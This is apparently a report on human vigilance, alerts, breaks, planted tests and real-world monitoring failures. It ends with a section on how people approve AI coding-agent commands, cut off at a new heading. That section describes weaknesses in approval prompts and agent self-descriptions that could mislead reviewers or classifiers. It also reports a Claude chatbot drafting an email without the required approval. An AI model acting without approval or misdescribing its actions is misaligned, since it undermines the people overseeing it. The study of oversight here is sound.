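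Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, looked for signs in the eyes that could distinguish disengagement, in which a person puts less effort into the task, from the loss of alertness over a long watch. Twelve people aged 24 to 31 supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes, with a short break halfway. Four displays showed altitude, speed, heading and flap position, all of which fluctuated slightly. Occasionally the autopilot made a larger change to one of them, which lasted three seconds. Participants had to judge whether it went in the same direction (up or down) as the previous large change.

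The waits between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds, and the researchers assumed that people would disengage more during longer ones. Responses were about a quarter of a second slower after the longest waits than after the shortest. Accuracy stayed near 90% regardless of the wait and did not decline over the session. But the researchers excluded the roughly 10% of changes that participants did not answer, some of which they may have failed to notice.

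During long waits, people moved their eyes less often and looked at each place for longer. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, and their eyelids seemed to droop, though this last result was less certain. These differences in group averages were too small to reveal much about a person at a given moment. A program trained to predict from eye movements whether the next response would be fast or slow was right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

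The two experiments also produced conflicting results on blinking. People blinked more when they reported unrelated thoughts in the 2018 experiment, but slightly less during long waits in the 2026 one. Waiting may not make the mind wander as the researchers assumed, or the signs of mind wandering may vary with the task. An eye tracker could therefore show that a developer looked at an agent's log every two minutes, which is the kind of evidence needed in the dispute over complacency, but it could not yet show how much the developer took in.

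## Alerts, breaks, feedback and planted tests

No instrument yet reliably measures how much a person takes in, so most remedies for inattention work without that measurement. Alerts direct people back to the display when something may be wrong. Breaks and feedback are meant to keep them attentive throughout a session, and planted tests change how often they expect to find a problem.

### Alertness cues and alerts

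A general alertness cue, such as the telephone call that urged Mackworth's participants to try harder, prompts people to be ready without indicating what is wrong or where. A specific alert points to the item that needs attention. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research, describes software that marks areas of an X-ray image that might contain explosives. Even well-trained screeners can find explosives hard to spot, because without a detonator and wires they often look like a harmless organic mass. A visibly failed test works as a specific alert for a programmer.

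Specific alerts and general cues can both make a person look sooner. A specific alert can also raise h, the chance that the person recognises a problem once they look, because it narrows the search. A general cue should help a developer whose mind has wandered, but not one who reads a dangerous command and thinks it is safe.

The evidence for general cues is mixed. Mackworth's telephone call improved detection, but the display warning of more signals did not. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) cites an experiment by Steinkrauss and colleagues in which people had to respond to most of a series of slowly changing images and hold back for a few. Unusually fast responses can lead to errors in this task, so the researchers gave feedback whenever someone sped up. The feedback changed response speed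 but had little effect on errors.

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested adding a directional alert to a general one. Eighteen people supervised a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. After about ten seconds of uneventful travel, a one-second sound signalled a hazard, and up to three other vehicles converged from different directions. In some trials, participants also wore a vest that vibrated on the part of the body facing each vehicle. Participants then reported what they had noticed and rated their situational awareness and workload.

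With the vest, average awareness ratings rose from 16.0 to 21.5 for the drone and from 21.3 to at least 23.7 for the car. Workload ratings did not change significantly, though 18 people were too few to rule out a moderate increase. The awareness ratings may partly reflect confidence, since they were higher with the vest and no picture than with only the picture. The published comparisons also don't cover the share of hazards that people detected. Every trial contained a hazard and every vibration pointed to a real one, so participants never had to decide whether to believe an alert.

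Wang and colleagues cite other work in which a two-stage warning improved drivers' awareness and reduced their stress compared with a single warning. They also cite a trade-off with car seat vibrations, which affected both how steadily people steered and how quickly they reacted.

### When most alerts are false

People who supervise an AI agent have to decide which alerts to believe, because detectors make mistakes and dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous, and a detector flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless actions, so only 90 of the 5,085 alerts, or about 1.8%, are real.

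In general:

share of alerts that are real = (prevalence × hit rate) / [prevalence × hit rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate]

At low prevalence, the false-alarm rate matters much more to this share than the hit rate does, as the following detectors show for the same 100,000 actions:

| Dangerous actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
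| 90% | 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 5% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

If the agent takes 12 actions a minute, the first detector raises an alert about every 100 seconds. A developer who takes a minute to check each alert will spend about 56 minutes per real problem and have little time left for the report. The developer can then reasonably finish a sentence before looking at an alert, which slows the response, or dismiss the alert unread. This is often called the cry-wolf effect. Even a short delay can make an alert useless if the command takes only five seconds to run.

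Alerts also do not remove the low-prevalence effect. Only 1.8% of the alerts are real, and each false one strengthens the developer's expectation that the next will be false too. In the baggage experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 30% of targets at 1% prevalence. If a developer who checks only the alerts misses the same share of real ones, the detector and the developer together catch 63% of the dangerous actions.

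That figure assumes that the developer catches none of the 10 dangerous actions that the detector missed, which are about 1 in 9,500 of the 94,915 unflagged actions. A person who trusts the detector has good reason to look at unflagged actions less often, so a detector can help people find the problems it flags while making them worse at finding the rest. If a developer used to read everything and caught 70% of the dangerous actions, reading only the alerts would save a great deal of reading, but it would improve detection only if they recognised more than 78% of the dangerous actions it flagged.

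### Pedals and buttons for confirming attention

Railways have long used devices that check whether the driver is awake. A dead-man pedal or an acknowledgement button requires the driver to make a simple movement from time to time.

Early trials found that drivers learn to operate devices such as the dead man's handle automatically. Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026) write in *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* that drivers can keep operating these devices correctly while their vigilance and awareness of the situation decline. They tested professional drivers, 14 in a simulator and six on a real train, before and after an hour-long listening task meant to tire them. They expected tired drivers to respond more slowly and to miss more activations of the dead man's handle. Breathing rate and heart rate variability (the variation in the time between heartbeats) changed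 as expected, but the behavioural measures showed no clear pattern of fatigue. The samples were small, so this does not prove that fatigue has no effect on how drivers use the handle, but it agrees with the earlier trials.

Hemmerich and colleagues' review describes a distinction from earlier research that helps explain why a correct pedal press reveals so little. The pedal tests arousal vigilance, which is the ability to keep responding quickly to a stimulus that always calls for the same response. Supervising a train or an AI agent depends heavily on executive vigilance, which is the ability to detect a rare signal among other events and requires a decision each time.

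The devices can still reveal that a driver has collapsed or fallen asleep. A button labelled "still watching" would show that a developer was at the desk, but the developer could learn to press it without reading the agent's log. A question with a changing answer, such as which file the agent has just edited, would be harder to answer out of habit, but it would interrupt the developer's other work more.

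### Rest and switching tasks

Breaks are supposed to restore attention before detection declines too far. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after half an hour of rest, but few employers can offer that much between watches. European aviation rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review and then require at least ten minutes away from it, according to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018). Covering two X-ray machines continuously under this rule takes at least three people, though the person on break can do other work.

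The evidence for the 20-minute limit is weak. CASRA cites a study of airport checkpoint screeners in which detection fell by 2% after ten minutes when the workload was high, and then declined faster. But in *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020), screeners inspected simulated cabin baggage for an hour and their performance did not decline, whether or not they took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. The breaks did make the work less distressing. In a later trial, summarised in CASRA's *News & Newsletter*, security officers inspected images remotely for up to an hour. Sessions of 30 to 40 minutes seemed feasible if officers could stop early when their concentration dropped.

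Laboratory tasks in which detection reliably declines are a better test of breaks, because breaks can't improve detection that would have stayed steady without them. Even on these tasks, the results vary. In *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement* (2022), one-minute pauses between blocks restored performance. In *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement* (2022), people responded faster immediately after a 15-minute rest, but the benefit was gone by the end of the session. The same research group had earlier found no benefit from a five-minute rest.

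*Give me a break!* (2022), a meta-analysis of breaks shorter than ten minutes, found that they reduced fatigue and helped people feel more energetic. They improved performance at clerical and creative work but not at cognitively demanding tasks, and longer breaks helped more. Some of the disagreement about watching tasks may be due to measurement. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* (2022) reports that tests with rare targets are less reliable than tests that require constant responses, because each person produces few responses to score.

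If performance declines because people lose hold of the goal, switching to another task might help even without rest. In 2011, Ariga and Lleras reported that brief, rare switches to a different task prevented the vigilance decrement. They argued that briefly dropping the goal and resuming it keeps it active. A 2012 follow-up by other researchers cast doubt on this, and on the value of cues that only called for attention. In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) interrupted a visual watching task with complete rest, a watching task that used letters, or more of the same task. They concluded that rest worked best.

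A developer who turns from an agent's log to a report is switching tasks rather than resting. The agent also goes unwatched during that time, whereas no double jumps that mattered occurred during the break in Mackworth's clock test. Pausing the agent would solve this problem but delay its work.

### Telling people how well they are doing

People may not notice that their detection is declining, especially if nobody tells them about the signals they missed. Periodic feedback gives them a score to compare with their goal. Feedback after every answer, by contrast, can make people more reluctant to report rare signals.

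Robison and colleagues tested periodic feedback in three experiments with a fast, difficult task. A grey character flashed for 40 milliseconds about once a second, and students pressed a key if it was a zero but not if it was a D or a backward D. One character in six was a zero. Both groups had a ten-second pause every 90 characters. The feedback group then saw a score for the last block, which was the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, while the control group saw only a countdown.

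In the first experiment, 595 students did the task for nine minutes. Sensitivity fell by 0.60 standard deviations between the first and last blocks in the control group and hardly changed in the feedback group. Part of the difference came from an early improvement in the feedback group when people saw their first score. From the second block onwards, sensitivity declined in both groups, by 0.50 standard deviations without feedback and 0.27 with it. In the second experiment, 99 students worked for 18 minutes, and sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and 0.40 with it.

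Both groups had the same pauses, so extra rest cannot explain the benefit. Robison and colleagues take this as evidence against the resource-depletion theory, because seeing a score should not restore mental resources if only rest can. A defender of the theory could reply that feedback led people to devote more of their shrinking resources to the task.

The third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, found no benefit from feedback. These students performed better from the start and scored higher on tests of reasoning. In combined data from different experiments, feedback helped people with low reasoning scores most and those with the highest scores hardly at all. This might explain the failed replication, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and the third experiment also took place in a different setting.

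Most of the earlier studies that Robison and colleagues reviewed found that feedback improved detection, but several did not. In one study, soldiers who had received feedback while training to detect improvised bombs did better than others on a later test without feedback, but their detection still declined over time.

The main practical difficulty with feedback is that someone has to know the right answers, as with any measure of detection. Robison and colleagues mention two ways around this. In a reaction-time experiment, asking people to rate their own performance reduced the decline about as much as real feedback did. False feedback has also helped in some studies, but an employer who used it would be deceiving the people whose judgement it relied on.

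### Bursts of frequent targets

Planted tests make feedback possible because their answers are known, and they also make the problems that monitors look for more common. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales say the idea is older than airport screening, citing a 1964 remark by Donald Broadbent about proposals for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe a 2007 experiment in which Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers search 1,000 simulated X-ray images of luggage without feedback. Only 2% of the images contained a target. Among these images, the researchers inserted planted tests in ten bursts of 40 images. Half the images in the bursts contained a target, and people learned whether their answers were right. With these bursts added, people missed no larger a share of targets in the ordinary images than in the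 bursts. According to Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this was the only one of seven methods the group tried that increased detection of rare targets.

The bursts had lowered the criterion, so the gain came with more false alarms, while sensitivity stayed about the same. Two later studies, of airport screeners and of laboratory staff who look for cervical cancer, found that bursts lowered the criterion and also improved sensitivity. The effect fades within a few dozen images, so the bursts have to be frequent. In the 2007 experiment, the bursts added 40% to the number of images.

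### Scattering the tests through the work

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered single planted tests, called probes, among the real items. In the first of four experiments, this worked about as well as one burst of probes halfway through. In the fourth, 81 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. The ordinary session had 150 displays, 30 of them with a target. The session with probes added 50 displays that all contained a target, which raised the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40%.

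Students found 68.7% of the real targets without probes and 74.4% with them, and false-alarm rates stayed below 1.8%. Most of the gain was for the letter that appeared in 80% of the probes. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In an earlier experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the probes.

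Eye tracking in the third experiment helps explain this. People looked first at the distractors that resembled the frequently planted letter, and they less often missed a target by failing to look at it. The benefit did not require feedback, but Becker and colleagues recommend giving it because a probe people don't notice cannot change what they expect.

They believe that probes improved sensitivity, but false alarms were too rare for them to calculate it properly. A lower criterion could also have produced the extra hits, and it would have raised a false-alarm rate of 1% only to about 1.5%, which could easily go unnoticed. The eye movements show that people searched differently, which favours the sensitivity explanation.

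If the result applies to AI agents, planting dangerous deletion commands would help a developer notice deletions but might not help them notice leaked passwords. Becker and colleagues leave open whether a varied set of probes, such as guns, knives and bombs, could make people better at finding weapons in general.

### More hits for more false alarms

The case for planted tests is weaker when targets are hard to tell from harmless items. Chen and Howe compared them with double reading, in which two people examine each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Having only one person read each image frees half of the reading time, which Chen and Howe used for catch trials, extra images that always contained a target. These raised the prevalence of targets from 4% to 44%. Chen and Howe told participants about the catch trials in advance, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

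In the first experiment, people looked for a faint T on a noisy background. Catch trials increased hits and probably false alarms, and there was weak evidence that they improved sensitivity. The second experiment used blurred discs that looked more like tumours. Hits rose again, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity was no better than with double reading. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial. Only 14 people served as first readers in each experiment, and most had no training in mammography, but the rise in false alarms in the second experiment was clear.

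A lower criterion can still be worth having if misses are much more harmful than false alarms. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 answers 1,000 approval prompts, 10 of them for dangerous commands. Lowering the criterion, c, from 1 to 0.5 raises the number of dangerous commands refused from 5 to about 7, and the number of harmless ones refused from about 23 to 66. The change is worthwhile if approving a dangerous command does at least 23 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one.

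### Fictional threats at airports

Airports already use planted tests on a large scale. Threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of guns, bombs and other threats into scans of passengers' bags. A screener who reports one learns immediately that it was a test. At many airports, under European rules, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

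It is harder to establish whether the system improves detection of real threats. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted it, compared with airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. Performance data from the US system are classified, which limits outside study of how often to insert test threats and which ones to use.

Tests that look artificial also weaken the measure. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from a European airport where screeners detected 88% of the fictional threats. The sample deliberately included extra missed images. After correcting for this, they found that 34% looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of threats projected onto loose items in trays but 8% of those projected onto bags.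 Screeners who learn to spot the artefacts could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

A score from a few tests is also unreliable for judging individuals. Someone who really detects 88% of threats could plausibly score 75% on one set of 20 tests and 95% on the next. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) therefore recommends pooling many results and using a large, representative library of threats. Employers need to track false alarms as well as the detection rate.

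Planted tests for people who supervise AI agents would need similar care. A planted command has to look like something the agent might do, and approving it must not cause damage. The number of tests could also become a burden. If 1 in 1,000 real prompts is dangerous, raising the prevalence to 10% takes about 110 planted commands for every 1,000 real ones. Far fewer would be enough to estimate a whole team's detection rate, but they might not change how often any one developer expects to see a dangerous command.

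## Drivers, pilots and security screeners at work

Most of the experiments on watching and multitasking tested students or other volunteers, who lost nothing by missing a signal. People who supervise machines for a living have training, experience and strong reasons to stay alert. These advantages do not remove the low-prevalence effect, since radiologists and airport screeners also miss rare targets. Training, experience and motivation might still reduce lapses of attention while a machine does most of the work. Studies of drivers, pilots and air traffic controllers provide some evidence on whether they do.

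### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), using the car's sensor data and video from a camera facing the employee.

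The operator had completed Uber's three-week training, which covered pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, and had driven the same route 73 times in automated mode. Uber banned phone use at the wheel, but her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. In the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

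The final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five. The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. It recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second without alerting the operator, because Uber wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

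Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. In simulations by Volvo, which made the car, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Uber therefore relied on the operator to catch whatever its software missed.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. Someone who looks away for five seconds can miss that entire window, so periodic checks are not enough in this job. The operator did respond quickly to an alert about 19 minutes before the crash, when the car warned her that it was handing back control and she took control three seconds later. When the software failed to handle the pedestrian, it did not alert her in time.

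The NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Moray and Inagaki's objection, that an investigator must show that a person looked less often than was optimal, is weaker here than usual. The camera recorded where she looked, the pedestrian was in plain view, and the job required constant watching. But the recordings can't show whether reliable automation caused the distraction. She may have come to believe over 73 trips that the car could manage alone, or she may have been willing to use a phone at the wheel for other reasons.

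Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop from the passenger seat. Uber then made recording easier with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do. It also noted that a second person can remind the first of their duties. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. The NTSB considered these changes a start, but it had no figures on whether operators noticed more hazards afterward.

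### Drivers over weeks and months

One crash can't show how common such inattention is, but the use of partial automation in ordinary cars gives a broader picture. The automation steers and controls speed, while the driver remains responsible for watching the road.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, describes two month-long studies in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. In one, run with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 29 volunteers drove Volvos equipped with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system. They were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do other things with their eyes and hands when the system was on than when they drove unassisted. But drivers choose when to switch the system on, and they may do so on easy roads, where they would feel freer to look away anyway.

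According to CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction*, one group of volunteers had the standard software, another had improved lane centring, and a third had updated attention reminders. The first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. Distraction in the third group did not rise, but it was high throughout, at more than 30% of the time they used the system. This is close to the Tempe operator's 34%, although the two figures measure different things. Each group had only about ten people, and the researchers could not say whether the software explained the differences between the groups.

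The other study followed 14 people, all new to partial automation, who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with the system on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles, according to Fast Company Middle East. On average they responded within three seconds, usually by nudging the steering wheel. Many soon learned the interval between reminders. A nudge shows that a hand is near the wheel, but a driver can give one while looking at a phone, much as train drivers can operate a dead man's handle from habit. Uber's later camera system responds to where people look, which is a closer measure of attention.

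An earlier study, IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, also found a change over time. After a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning. They were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

A change over weeks is too slow to be the vigilance decrement. It looks more like the complacency seen in the simulated cockpit. Drivers may learn over a month that they rarely need to intervene, and so watch the car less.

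Attention may also fall within minutes of switching the automation on. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017) had 20 people with no experience of automated driving make six simulator trips of five to six minutes each, three by hand and three with partial automation. During each trip, participants pressed a button whenever they heard a high tone among more frequent low ones. The researchers recorded the P3, a brain response to the tones that tends to be smaller when people pay less attention to them.

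The P3 was smaller when the car drove itself, and participants rated those trips as less demanding. Solís-Marcos and colleagues suggest that people's attentional capacity may shrink to fit an easy task, an idea Young and Stanton had proposed earlier. This could explain why automation didn't leave participants with more attention for the tones. The P3 also became smaller as the session went on, which Solís-Marcos and colleagues attribute to fatigue. A weaker brain response to tones doesn't establish that drivers would miss a hazard on the road, though they cite other work in which people reacted less smoothly to a possible collision after less than five minutes of automated driving.

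As of 2026, it is unclear whether the added distraction causes more crashes. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, an IIHS executive says that the data show more distraction and no benefit from combining lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The institute's president, David Harkey, said in WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026) that such systems can have a safety benefit, but he worried that they encourage risky behaviour. Both could be right if the automation prevents some crashes and inattentive drivers cause others.

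### Airline pilots on a routine flight

In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet were so occupied with a burned-out indicator light that they did not notice the aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by dividing the work between a pilot who flies and a pilot who monitors. The monitoring pilot has to call out when the aircraft approaches or leaves an assigned altitude, so that both pilots know what it is doing.

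In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) tested how reliably pilots make these calls. They studied 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full-motion simulator used for airline training. Each pilot monitored three flight segments of about 16 minutes while another airline pilot flew the aircraft and followed requests but did not volunteer help. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the monitoring pilot whether they were thinking about the flight.

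The pilots missed 35 of 142 altitude calls, or 25%, and only one pilot made every call. They did no worse at the end of a segment than at the beginning. The segments were long enough for some of the usual laboratory decline to show. But the pilots rarely watched without interruption for more than a few minutes, because they also had to answer the radio, talk to the other pilot and operate equipment. These activities took up about 22% of their time and were associated with many of the misses:

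| What the pilot was doing when a call was due | Calls made |
|---|---|
| Only monitoring | 82% (93 of 113) |
| Talking or operating equipment | 42% (11 of 26) |

Pilots did not seem to arrange their other tasks around the calls, because they were about as likely to be busy when a call was due as at any other time. They may have had little choice, since air traffic control decides when to speak to them. A developer writing a report can often finish a sentence before turning to an agent, but colleagues and deadlines can also interrupt at the wrong moment.

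The pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight on 36% of the occasions when the experimenter asked. Such thoughts were less common when they were busy (10%) than when they were only monitoring (43%). The effect on their calls depended on the phase of flight:

| Next report after a call was due | Calls made during arrival | Calls made during approach |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about the flight | 91% | 70% |
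| Thinking about something else | 68% | 92% |

During an arrival, the pilot always has another altitude call to prepare for, but during an approach, the pilot often has nothing to call until the controller gives the next instruction. On approaches, 84% of pilots' unrelated thoughts came during such gaps, compared with 39% on arrivals. Casner and Schooler suggest that pilots often let their minds wander when they knew it was safe, and missed calls when they had no convenient time for it. Experience may help people choose these moments, but only if they know when the next signal could come, which an AI agent's log rarely shows.

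Being assigned to monitor also seemed to increase unrelated thoughts in itself. When automation did most of the flying, pilots in the flying role reported unrelated thoughts 21% of the time and those in the monitoring role 41% of the time, even though both mainly had to watch the same system. The monitoring pilots' thoughts did not differ significantly when the other pilot flew by hand instead of using automation. People may feel less involved when someone else is responsible for the controls, even if that person is working hard.

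Making an altitude call differs from detecting a rare failure. The pilots knew that calls were coming, so low prevalence does not explain the misses, and some may have noticed the altitude but forgotten to speak. Casner and Schooler could associate 23 of the 35 misses with other tasks, unrelated thoughts or both, which leaves about a third unexplained. They asked a question only every two minutes, so they could easily have missed brief lapses. The result is still a reason not to assume that long experience makes people reliable monitors, since these pilots missed calls even though they knew that experimenters were observing them.

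Having more people watch does not guarantee that one of them will notice a problem either. In 2013, none of the four pilots in the cockpit of an airliner approaching San Francisco noticed in time that it had slowed to an unsafe speed, although an instrument directly in front of them showed it. Uber's return to two operators may have improved safety, but two people in the same car can become distracted at the same time.

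### Controllers watching automated traffic

Air traffic controllers may increasingly have to supervise software that keeps aircraft apart. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, simulated such work with professional Italian controllers and traffic data from Munich airport. The abstract lists ten controllers, but the methods section lists 14. Each supervised two 45-minute scenarios and was to intervene only if aircraft came too close together. In one, the automation did nearly everything throughout. In the other, a program could return most of the work to the controller, or take it back, every five minutes depending on the controller's brain activity.

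A vigilance index based on electrical brain activity fell significantly during both scenarios. This suggests that giving some of the work back to the controllers did not keep them fully alert, whereas handing back the gauges in the simulated cockpit had improved detection.

The index is a weak substitute for measuring detection, though. To create it, Sebastiani and colleagues trained a program to distinguish the first five minutes of a 15-minute scenario from the last five, and assumed that vigilance was high at the start and low at the end. Anything else that changes with time, such as getting used to the equipment, could also lower the index. In a separate laboratory test with 13 students, reaction times slowed over ten minutes, but their correlation with a similar index was only −0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. The researchers did not report whether the controllers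 missed any conflicts between aircraft, so the experiment can't show that the controllers became worse at their job.

### Screeners and limits on watching time

Detection at work does not always decline with time, and it did not decline among the professional screeners who inspected simulated cabin baggage for an hour. Their task may help explain this. Donnelly and colleagues report that screeners often spend only about six seconds on an image, and that long queues put them under pressure. Each image also requires a decision, so screeners respond about ten times a minute, while someone watching a log may have no reason to respond for hours. Screeners can clear nearly empty trays almost at a glance, and if an image is too cluttered to judge, they can send the bag for a hand search. A reviewer of approval prompts would have a similar option if they could pass a doubtful command to a colleague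 instead of allowing or refusing it.

A screener who spends six seconds on each image can inspect about 200 images within the European limit of 20 minutes. The main evidence for this limit is the small decline found at busy checkpoints. That finding does not necessarily conflict with the hour-long experiment, because a simulation lacks the noise and impatient passengers of a real checkpoint. The experiment was also much shorter than a working shift, so it does not show that screeners could work all day without breaks.

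Uber's limits for its test operators were much looser. Before the crash, operators could drive for at most four and a half hours before a compulsory break of 20 to 40 minutes, and the company recommended a 20-minute break every two and a half hours. Afterwards it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a compulsory break after two. Even that two-hour limit is six times as long as the European rule lets screeners watch without a break, although an operator has only seconds to act when the system misses a pedestrian.

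Neither limit would have prevented the crash, which happened after 39 minutes on public roads. The operator's longest look away came only about a quarter of an hour into the drive, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor. Uber later adopted a fatigue policy based on a programme for commercial drivers. Such rules can keep tired people from driving, but they do little about a rested person who has stopped watching. Supervision, a second operator or automatic braking is more relevant in that case.

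### Misses that nobody records

In ordinary work, most lapses have no consequences and leave no record. The Tempe operator looked away for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road where the crash happened 23.5 minutes later. Nothing happened the first time, and without the crash, probably nobody would have watched the video. Investigators who start from an accident therefore find lapses that did harm, but they can't tell how many similar lapses were harmless.

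Company records have the same problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found video of 18 operators breaking its phone rule. This count doesn't show how common phone use was, because managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a possible offence. The operator in the crash had no disciplinary record, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her videos before the crash.

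Cameras also reveal more than official crash reports do. Krome (2026) reports in *Why The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study May Be The Most Important Ever* that inattention was linked to about 80% of crashes recorded by cameras inside ordinary drivers' cars, whereas US police reports for 2024 list distraction in 12%. An officer who arrives after a crash usually has to rely on what the driver admits. The two figures come from different periods and may define inattention differently, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the police miss.

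People's accounts can be wrong as well. The Tempe operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no input from her. For Nordhoff (2024), *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, 103 Tesla users were interviewed about why they or their cars switched the automation off. A keyword count found 138 mentions of drivers stepping in because they expected the automation to fail, and 19 of the car switching itself off because the driver had stopped paying attention. These counts don't measure how often drivers caught failures, because drivers can't report failures they didn't notice. The sample was also unusual, as Nordhoff recruited mainly through online Tesla communities and 91% of the participants were men.

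Serious crashes are rare, so directly comparing the accident records of self-driving vehicles and human drivers requires a great many miles. Harkey told WTOP News that self-driving vehicles have covered only a fraction of the distance that people drive, and that it could take several more years to establish how safe they are by comparison. Counting disasters would be a similarly slow way to measure how well people supervise AI agents. An employer can learn more by re-examining the logged actions that people allowed.

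## What people catch when an AI agent asks for approval

Approval prompts require an answer, so the makers of coding agents can count how often people approve. The makers can also measure what people catch by planting a dangerous command among harmless ones, as Anthropic did in an experiment published in August 2026.

### What a prompt shows

Claude Code's manual mode requires approval for file changes and shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), except for read-only commands listed in Anthropic's documentation, such as those that show a folder's contents or search a file. Any command that the software can't fully analyse, or that is longer than 10,000 characters, still requires approval.

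The documentation gives the example of an agent that wants to run a program's tests. The prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself ("npm test") and four options:

- Allow the command once.
- Allow it and stop asking about commands that begin with "npm test".
- Allow it and switch to auto mode, which leaves such decisions to a classifier.
- Refuse.

Three of the four options let the command run, though the auto mode option doesn't appear on every prompt. Refusing also disrupts the work most, because the agent stops unless the person types a reason. If they do, the agent receives it and continues.

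The agent writes the description, so a developer who reads "Run the test suite" but not the command itself is relying on the agent's account of its own action. In auto mode, Anthropic hides these descriptions and the agent's other explanations from the classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision.

Reading the command may not be enough either. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the reader much less information than a plan or a marked-up list of file changes. For example, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. In the 290 incident reports the paper analyses, problems with user review contributed to 105 incidents. Users had turned on automatic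 approval in 80 of these and faced an uninformative prompt in 31, with some overlap. Like accident investigations, these reports can't show how often prompts fail.

Agents sometimes act without showing the approval prompt a user expects. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time, and the main alternative was automated review that users could barely see or control. Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval".

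### One dangerous command per session

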